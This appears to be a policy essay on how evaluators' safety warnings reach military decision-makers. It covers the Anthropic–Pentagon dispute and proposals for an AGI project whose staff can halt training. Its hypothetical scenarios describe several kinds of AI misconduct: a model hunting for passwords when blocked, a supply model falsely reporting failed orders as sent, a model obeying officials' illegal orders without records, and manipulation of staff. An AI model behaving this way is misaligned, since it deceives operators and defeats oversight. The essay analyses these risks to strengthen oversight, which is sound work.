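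No study appears to have compared officers, civil servants and contractors who raised the same technical warning, so it is unclear how much the differences in the table affect what people actually do. Employees who keep quiet tend to be thinking about their boss rather than the law. An evaluator who sees a colleague win her job back after seven years may be glad the law exists but still not want to use it.

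## What if the experts work for the companies that built the model?

The people who know a frontier model best usually work for the company that trained it, so choosing between officers and civil servants does not settle who has authority over them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do that. Other companies have accepted looser terms.

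Suppose a military depot orders spare parts with an AI agent that runs on a commercial model. A researcher at the company that built the model finds in tests that it often looks for passwords when something blocks its task, but she has never heard of the depot. The military engineer who maintains the agent can read its logs, but she doesn't know that the model has done this elsewhere. Putting a general or a civil servant in charge of the depot's AI would change who the engineer reports to, but the researcher would still report to the company.

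### Useful experts who are hard to control

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a government cannot both fully control private experts and get the most out of them. The experts know things the government doesn't, so they can put in too little effort, or develop and sell the technology in ways the government dislikes. Tighter control reduces both risks but makes the experts less useful. The Pentagon values commercial AI companies partly because they don't work like traditional defense contractors, and a company that needs permission for everything will start to work like one.

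The theory describes four ways for a government to handle its dependence on the companies' experts. It can pool its expertise with the companies' (collaborative capacity-building), mostly let the companies write their own rules (soft regulation), or build enough expertise to do without them (centralized capacity-building). It can also keep relying on them under binding rules, with monitoring and penalties (hard regulation).

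The choice depends on two pressures. Rapid technological change moves the best knowledge into companies, which makes a government reluctant to interfere with them. Competition with a rival power makes it want more control. Johansen and Kruck tested this on American policy toward autonomous weapons:

| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Predicted approach | Period in the United States |
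|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | Centralized capacity-building | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defense as China, and AI was just recovering from years of stagnation. The research agency DARPA funded AI work and took part in it alongside universities and companies. AI patents nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010, and the government largely left companies alone. By 2015 the United States was spending less than four times as much on defense as China. The Pentagon tried to build more in-house expertise and founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. AI development then sped up again, with patents rising by 63% from 2021 to 2022. The government bought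 more from companies but also banned exports of advanced chips to China and tightened checks on the drones it used.

Each approach disappointed people and led to the next. During the period of soft regulation, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a program for networked vehicles. Officials struggled to oversee the company, partly because the government had fewer skilled people. They eventually canceled the program. When the Pentagon later tried to hire its own experts, companies often outbid it.

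Party politics doesn't explain the pattern well. George W. Bush left companies mostly alone, as did Barack Obama in his first term, and the first Trump administration continued the centralization that began in Obama's second term.

The most serious objection is that the dates may be wrong. Johansen and Kruck say technological change slowed in the mid to late 2010s, mainly because the number of patents leveled off. But some of the most important advances in deep learning, the method behind today's models, came in those years. They also say the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months by the early 2020s, but OpenAI had published the same figure in 2018 for models trained since 2012. If change was already that fast, the theory predicts hard regulation in the late 2010s, but the Pentagon was trying to build its own expertise then. Each row of the table has only one example,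 so a single dating mistake matters a good deal.

The trade-off does not depend on those dates. It means that anyone running a military AI program may be unable to tell whether a company is withholding its model for a good technical reason or being uncooperative.

### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of the public evidence about the later dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defense work were already looser than its ordinary terms. They allowed offensive cyber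 operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That fall the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, and asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Starting December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

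Amodei's case about autonomous weapons was mainly technical. From training and testing Claude, Anthropic thought it could not yet do this work reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A company's evaluators are well placed to know this kind of thing, like the detector's failure in snow. The case about surveillance was partly technical too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He may be right, but training a model gives a company no special authority over what the law should be.

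The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Feaver's defense of civilians' right to be wrong supports Hegseth's position. Nobody elected Amodei, and another supplier might set conditions that Anthropic's admirers would find appalling. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack from a drone swarm would have little time for such a call.

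Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Relying on the word "lawful" is also a problem, because a company that accepts all lawful uses is accepting some rules that its customer can change later. Many of the American rules on autonomous weapons come from Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can rewrite. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the Secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing it.

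### The deadline

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

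Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

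Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the officials who recommended the designation cited a risk analysis from the Chief Information Officer instead and attached Michael's memo. Michael was leading the negotiations and was responsible for expanding the department's use of AI, so he had some of the same conflict of interest as a program manager who rates the hazards of his own program.

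### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two laws. The California case concerned section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused section 3252. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order permanently blocks the measures challenged in that case.

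The government had already retreated from the broadest of them. According to a law-firm post, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers told the court that military contractors could keep using Claude for their other work, and that the designation would not even stop them from using it as a tool to write software for the Pentagon.

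The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 supply chain law. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon gets AI during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

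The courts also emphasized different facts about Claude. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests and then have no further contact with it. In the incident the government cited most in the California case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military can reasonably worry that a model might refuse an order, and that risk is a good reason to test the model thoroughly or buy a different one, but it is much weaker evidence that the maker is a saboteur.

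On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court changes its ruling, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands despite Anthropic's victory in California.

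### What the company can see of a war

While the lawyers argued, the military was using commercial AI in operations. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) repeats an allegation that the military used Claude, inside Palantir's software, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans made the final decisions in that conflict. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* alleges that the United States used Claude in Iran to approve AI-generated targets in bulk.

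Anthropic's staff would have trouble checking how the military uses its model. According to Lin's order, the company hands over the model and cannot see what military users type into it. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the system cannot intervene. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the contractual ban on autonomous killing.

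The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. This arrangement sensibly keeps a seller from grading its own product. But the testers can look only for faults they think of, and Anthropic's researchers may know of others.

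One complaint in Michael's memo shows how hard it is for a company to ask questions. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive said something to a software vendor that Michael took as questioning Claude's use in the operation. The court record does not establish whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael had some reason for alarm, since a supplier asking about an operation in progress could endanger it. But if the executive was asking whether Claude could do the job, somebody at the Pentagon should have wanted to answer.

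### What other companies accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that they agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". This wording resembles what Anthropic had rejected, but it doesn't show what other conditions each contract contains.

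OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved after the military began using its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff in a leaked memo that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his judgment deserves some caution.

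Keeping cleared engineers involved could help a lot in the parts-ordering case. One of them could read the agent's logs, recognize the password habit and explain it to the military engineer. But the cleared engineer would still work for a company that wants its contract renewed, and her job might mainly be to keep the software running. It is also unclear whether the May agreements kept this arrangement or allowed such engineers to stop anything.

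Hegseth treated other vendors' silence about autonomous weapons as a point in their favor. Those vendors may have better models, or they may think the decision belongs to the customer. They may also have the same doubts but not want to lose a large contract. Their silence doesn't settle the question, just as the hospital units that reported few errors were not necessarily the safest. At least some of their employees disagreed with the government. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in the D.C. Circuit, which is an indirect way for engineers to reach the Pentagon.

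### Executives in uniform

The Army has brought in people from technology companies more directly, by making them officers. In June 2025 it commissioned four executives as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, according to *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026). The other two were Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

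They advise senior military leaders directly on AI, cybersecurity and data. The Army says they have held brainstorming sessions on munitions supply chains, industrial investment, and strategies for autonomous systems and drone defense. They must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely. On duty they are officers under the Army's orders, but for most of the year they answer to their companies or investors.

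The Army pays very little for advice from people who know what the industry can build, but some of their companies also sell to the military. Palantir, for instance, builds the Maven Smart System, so its chief technology officer is advising on military AI while his company has a large financial interest in it. This matters even if he does nothing improper, because he could sincerely believe that the Army needs more software of the kind he knows best. A rule that kept him out of decisions about Palantir's contracts would help with the obvious conflicts, but general advice about autonomy can also affect what the Army buys next.

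In 1943 Groves wanted to commission physicists so that they would take orders, whereas Detachment 201 uses commissions mainly to give its members access. Most of that access has gone to people who run technology companies or build products, and a researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior is unlikely to be invited. The Navy is also recruiting commercial technologists for its reserve (Jamison, 2026, *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts*). Its search might reach more junior people, but an evaluator who joined would still spend most of her year working for her company.

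### What the Senate bill would require

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make companies tell the Pentagon more about their models. Vincent reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. The Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the regulations.

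Companies would have to describe their security practices and who can access their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also have to report past cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting on its own without being prompted, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model.

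The seven-day rule could get the researcher's finding about passwords to the Pentagon. But the seven days begin when the company discovers that a problem is "material", or important enough to matter, and her managers could spend two months deciding whether it was. Under the provisions Vincent describes, the company would make the report, so the researcher would gain no way to send her own if her managers disagreed with her. Banks says the bill will also help the Pentagon stop insider threats, and a researcher who complains outside her company may worry that she will be counted as one.

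Still, the bill would give the Pentagon information it cannot easily get from its own tests. A company sees its model fail for thousands of customers, including on tasks a military tester has not chosen to test. The reports would be more useful if they reached testers, but the provisions Vincent describes are about informing Pentagon leadership.

### Whom can the company's researcher call?

At present, a company expert's most effective route to the Pentagon's leaders is through her chief executive. Amodei could email the under secretary and then meet Hegseth in person, access the evaluator with the snow pictures could not expect. Amodei's technical concern reached the top of the Pentagon without any officer or civil servant softening it. Hegseth heard it, called it understandable and made a different decision, as he was entitled to do. His later attempt to ban all contractors from doing business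 with the company is harder to defend, because he could have bought another model.

This route works only if the chief executive agrees with the researcher and is willing to annoy a large customer. If he disagrees, she has roughly the same options as any contractor's employee, including legal protection for a narrow set of disclosures. Without a security clearance, she may also be unable to find out whether the military uses her model in a way that makes the fault dangerous.

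There are good reasons to be careful about giving a company researcher more influence. Her employer is a seller that could benefit from warnings that lead to extra work or make a competitor's model look unsafe. She may know a lot about passwords but little about why a unit needs its spare parts tonight. Giving hundreds of company researchers a direct line to military commanders could also leak secrets and produce more warnings than anyone could read.

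But these are mostly reasons not to let her decide how the military uses the model, and weaker reasons to keep her from telling a military evaluator how it behaves. The military has its own interest in hearing this. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre recalls that in 2003 the Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its operators did not understand how the automation worked. After the second incident, the military effectively stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. By comparison, a warning that delayed the system by a month might have done little harm.

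Company safety staff should be able to give technical findings to the Pentagon's testers and to the official who accepts the risk, without their chief executive's approval. Neither the staff nor the chief executive should have a say in particular operations. Anthropic's suggestion of a phone call for exceptions came too close to giving the company that say. A company can reasonably refuse to sell a model for a purpose it considers unsafe, if it refuses before the contract begins and the government can use another supplier.

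Anthropic's refusal put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk, which makes its doubts about autonomous weapons more credible than a warning with no money at stake. Michael suspected that the company was also using the dispute for publicity, so the refusal may have been less costly than it looks. Other companies have now seen what happened to Anthropic, and some may report a fault only when a contract or a law requires it.

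## How could a government AI project be organized so that safety staff are heard?

An evaluator's warning would be most likely to be heard if a project could not put a model into use without the consent of people who had no deadline to meet, and if any official who overruled them had to tell Congress. The United States has not announced a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. But a congressional commission has asked for one, and the researcher Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse has described in some detail how its safety staff could stop it.

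### One recommendation and 26 challenges

The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation does not name anyone to run the program or mention evaluators. Since the money would go to companies, most of the engineers would presumably stay company employees.

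The government has since started a project with a similar name but a different purpose, which is to apply AI to science. President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025 (Department of Energy, 2026). The order describes challenges "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. By July 2026, the mission had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and more than 15 participating agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* criticizes the mission for having 26 goals when the Manhattan Project had one.

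As part of the mission, the Pentagon and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories plan to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components. This could free engineers from a lot of dull work, but it could also leave them less time to notice the agents' mistakes.

The administration has otherwise preferred to work through the companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the companies were developing secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In late September the White House announced an accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a "Super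 Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Three civilians, none of them an engineer, will serve on it: Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who will lead it.

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Trump has also been open to the government owning part of the AI companies. Ownership alone would not change much for an evaluator. If the government held a tenth of her company's shares, she would still report to a manager with a product to ship.

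### A project that its junior staff could stop

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could make building AGI less dangerous if it decides to try, without taking a position on whether it should. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She starts from the premise that the technical staff working with a model will usually be the first to know about a danger, but their organization will tend to favor people who think the danger is small.

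She would therefore make some reports mandatory. Technical teams would report regularly, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. They would also report each time the project's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set multiple. A project that scaled up a hundredfold would report six times if the multiple were two, but only twice if it were six. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, respectively, had adopted those multiples for their own tests.

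The reports would go to the board that oversees the project, to officials in the executive branch, and to separate audit and risk teams. Staff would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to justify stopping. Mandatory reporting also means that evaluators don't have to decide whether a finding is important enough to risk annoying their boss. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

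Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could also halt a training run by calling a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the pause. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, the engineer who called for the pause has to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If they find the concern credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and if the matter isn't settled at a lower level, the board decides whether to resume. The president could order a halt too.

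Toyota has a similar rule that lets any worker on the line pull a cord to stop production. But a worker at Toyota can usually point to a defect, such as a badly fitted door, while an engineer who stops a training run may have only an odd result and a bad feeling about it.

Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian leadership because the benefits and dangers of AGI would reach far beyond the military. She cites the Interim Committee of 1945 as a precedent, but that committee's four physicists could only advise, and she wants the board's experts to have votes. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid training a larger model and using a trained model inside the project.

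The board would vote before and after the main training, before staff began using the model for their own work, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority would have to accept it. A simple majority would be enough for smaller decisions that the board could reverse, such as a change in reporting rules.

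Hastings-Woodhouse does not fix the size of the board or of the supermajority. Take a board of five that needs four votes, and suppose that each member, judging independently, gets a model wrong 30% of the time:

| | Three votes needed | Four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of approving a dangerous model** | 16% | 3% |
| **Chance of rejecting a safe model** | 16% | 47% |

The stricter rule catches most of the dangerous models that a simple majority would let through, but it also rejects nearly half the safe ones. That tradeoff can be sensible for a step that nobody can undo. However, the 30% figure is invented, and real experts share many of the same blind spots, so an actual board would probably miss more of the dangerous models than the table shows.

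Two further groups would work below the board. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for flaws in the project's safety methods. A risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage but have no say in whether to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse separates estimating the risk from deciding whether to accept it because people who want to go ahead tend to see the risk as smaller.

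### Delay, sabotage, secrecy and an empty seat

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes the first objection, that her rules would slow the project down. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to wait until somebody did. She thinks the project should accept the delay, but a government that had started it to beat China would find that very hard.

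She replies that governments often misjudge how close their rivals are. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress for the lack of caution in developing the bomb. She would have an office separate from the builders track China's progress, so that people who wanted to go faster could not exaggerate the threat. This deals well with false alarms. But if China really were a few months behind, the board would have to weigh the danger from the model against the danger from China, and experts chosen for their technical knowledge have no special authority to make that choice.

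A spy, or an employee who hated the project, could also stop training runs for no good reason. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour. Ten one-hour false alarms a month would take up less than 2% of the time of a project that trains around the clock, leaving aside the trouble of restarting. She also considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a pause and the request would be reviewed quickly. Whether the review would be fast enough depends on how suddenly a model could become dangerous, and experts disagree about that.

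Secrecy makes the board harder to staff. Its members would need clearances that give them access to everything, knowledge of the dangers of advanced AI, and independence from the project. Few people meet all of these conditions. Many of the companies' experts might already be working for the project, and general AI researchers may not be good substitutes. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent evaluation groups and defense testing organizations.

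The hardest objection to answer is that a president could replace the board. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying the appointment rules of two nuclear safety bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five respected experts to the Safety Board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. She does not discuss what would happen if the president dismissed them. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. Congress could allow removal only for specified causes, as it did for the atomic energy commissioners in 1946, but presidents have disputed its power to impose such limits.

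A president could also leave seats empty, and the effect would depend on how Congress wrote the voting rule. If the law required four votes regardless of how many seats were filled, two vacancies would stop the project, which would give an impatient president a reason to fill them. If the rule counted only sitting members, the president could dismiss two critics and continue with the other three.

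### Five designs and one hidden failure

Suppose the Army is two weeks from fielding a model that arranges supplies for units in the field. An evaluator goes through 1,000 test runs and finds 40 in which an order failed. The model alerted its operator to 9 of these failures. In the other 31 runs, its reports showed the supplies as on their way. The program manager correctly points out that the model handled 96% of the orders correctly and works much faster than the clerks. The evaluator worries that a field hospital might wait all night for blood that nobody had sent.

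What happens next depends on the organization. The table assumes that people follow the rules and that the evaluator works for the testing side of each organization.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who can stop fielding | Who can overrule them | Who finds out about the overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian agency outside the Pentagon** | The agency's director | The director, until the Army has the model | The President | The agency and the Pentagon |
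| **Civilian-led office inside the Pentagon** | The head of the office and an under secretary | Either of them | The Deputy Secretary or the Secretary | Perhaps nobody outside the Pentagon |
| **Uniformed command with separate technical authority** | The technical authority and the commander | Either of them | The Secretary, if he is the first superior they share | Both chains of command |
| **Joint civilian and military leadership** | Both leaders | Either, by refusing to sign | The superior they share | Both leaders |
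| **Any of these with an outside board** | The board as well | The board too, by refusing its approval | Congress, by changing the law, or a president who replaces members | The board and Congress |

In a civilian agency, the evaluator is under less pressure from the Army's deadline. Her director can hold the model back, and an impatient general would have to persuade the Secretary to take the matter to the president. But two weeks before the deadline, the Army probably already has a copy so that its operators can practice. The agency would then have to ask for it back, as Sandia's engineers did with their bombs. It could issue the model with a license that expires, but few commanders would accept a supply system that a civilian office could switch off during a war.

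An office inside the Pentagon can act fastest, because the Secretary could stop the model with one telephone call. He could also let it go ahead just as quickly, ordinarily without having to tell anyone outside the Pentagon. The evaluator could then turn only to the inspector general or Congress, and both options carry risks.

A uniformed command hears safety staff better than civilians might expect, provided that its technical authority is really separate. The commander would then need that authority's approval to field the model, as in the Navy's submarine safety program, and the authority could withhold approval simply because evidence of safety was missing. The commander might even be the evaluator's best ally, since his own hospital would be waiting for the blood. But the reported plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command do not include a separate technical authority.

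Joint leadership requires a second person to approve decisions, which helps only if that person wants different things from the first. If the general and the civilian director both get credit for delivering on time, they may both approve. The civilian's approval is an even weaker check if the general also writes the civilian's performance review. The Navy's reactor program may have a better arrangement, with a single director whom no one can remove unless two secretaries agree.

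An outside board changes more, because staff could be required to report certain abilities to it, including a model's ability to conceal failures. The evaluator would then not have to persuade her superiors to pass the news on. The model would also stay out of use until the board approved it, so the manager would have to make the case for going ahead.

However, a binding veto over fielding would stretch Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Her board approves training and internal use, and she wants to keep it out of decisions about strategy as far as possible. Fielding a supply system during a war is partly a strategic decision. A binding veto would let two of five unelected experts keep a useful tool from troops in combat, and Feaver's defense of civilians' right to be wrong applies to the board's veto as much as to a general's. For fielding, Congress could instead let the Secretary overrule the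 board, but only personally and in writing, and require the board's findings to reach Congress unedited within a few days. The Secretary could still make a bad decision, but Congress would know about it.

All five designs can fail at the first step, when the evaluator's team leader reports the findings to his superiors. If he describes the 31 false reports as "occasional status errors", the director, the commander and the Secretary may never learn that there is a decision to make. A rule that the evaluator's own report must bypass the team leader would fix this. Hastings-Woodhouse's design includes such a rule, and the other four could adopt it without creating a board.

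### When the same people command the AI and its evaluators

An evaluator could also discover that a model obeys three particular officials even when they ask for something illegal, and that it keeps no record of having done so. This would be worse than a model that hides its mistakes. If those officials appoint her boss and control her clearance, her report will go to the people she is accusing.

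Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list an authoritarian power grab among the ways a national AI project could fail. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt the development of dangerous AI. They compare a national project with private development continuing roughly as it does today. They rate the risk of misuse as low for the national project, because fewer people would have the model, and high for private companies. But they rate the risk of locking in a bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as high for the national project and medium for the companies. These ratings are based on judgment, and Barnett and Scher oppose both options.

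Someone who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If AI could do enough of their work, the refusals would matter less. The people who examine the AI would then be among the few left who could notice the plot and object, so it would be important that the plotters did not employ them.

A uniformed command offers the least protection, because one officer could control the model, its evaluators and armed units. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for an internal coup, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses. Military intervention works only if the military is not part of the coup. A civilian-led office in the Pentagon is not much safer, because the same Secretary oversees both the office and the armed forces.

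A civilian agency keeps the people who build the model apart from the people with weapons, so a plot would need help from both organizations. But both answer to the president. If the president were involved, the evaluator would need to turn to someone he could not quickly replace, which in practice means Congress or the courts. Of the five designs, a civilian agency with an outside board that reports directly to Congress is therefore the best guard against a small group escaping its checks. It is also the slowest, and it gives the most people access to secrets that a foreign government would want to steal.

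The board would also be a small group with a great deal of power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limiting its authority to technical safety, though she admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurred. She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to work out.

Keeping the government out of AI can still leave dangerous decisions to one person. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The executives cannot kill millions in half an hour, but each can decide to release a model that other people might use to do great harm. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) concludes that such a technology is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) counters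 that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control in the name of safety. There is reason to fear both private and government control, and under either one, an evaluator needs to be able to report to someone the person in charge cannot fire.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Most of these designs borrow from the history of nuclear weapons and reactors, and AI differs from both in ways that matter for organizing a project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences they mention most often are that AI is software, that it develops very quickly, that private companies dominate it, and that other countries would struggle to verify limits on it. Governments also have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

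Physical custody is a much weaker safeguard for AI than for nuclear weapons, because software can be copied. When the Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs in its own storehouses, the military did not have them, but an AI agency that kept its model in a vault would achieve little if the Army or a spy already had a copy. AI is also harder to inspect, because while inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a data center running a forbidden computation shows no physical trace of it.

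AI changes so quickly that some nuclear safeguards would be nearly useless for it without changes. The weapons laboratories send the president letters once a year, which suits weapons that stay in service for decades. If an AI project also sent yearly letters, one might be about a model the project had already replaced.

The Los Alamos physicists could bargain with the Army, but they could not have built a bomb without the government. AI researchers can build frontier models at private companies, so they are freer to leave a government project that ignores them. This also strongly tempts the government to make leaving difficult.

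Nuclear engineers also have agreed numerical targets for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American regulators expect a reactor design to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. An evaluator who thinks a design misses that target can show her calculation to another engineer. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe, so a board of AI experts would have to rely more on its members' judgment. A president could more easily dismiss that judgment as opinion.

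Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. She gives the example of Soviet spies, who learned a good deal about the work at Los Alamos despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that an AI project could not count on a long secret lead. A plan to race ahead and leave the safety work until just before the end would therefore allow very little time for it. On this view, the safety staff need to be heard from the first training run.

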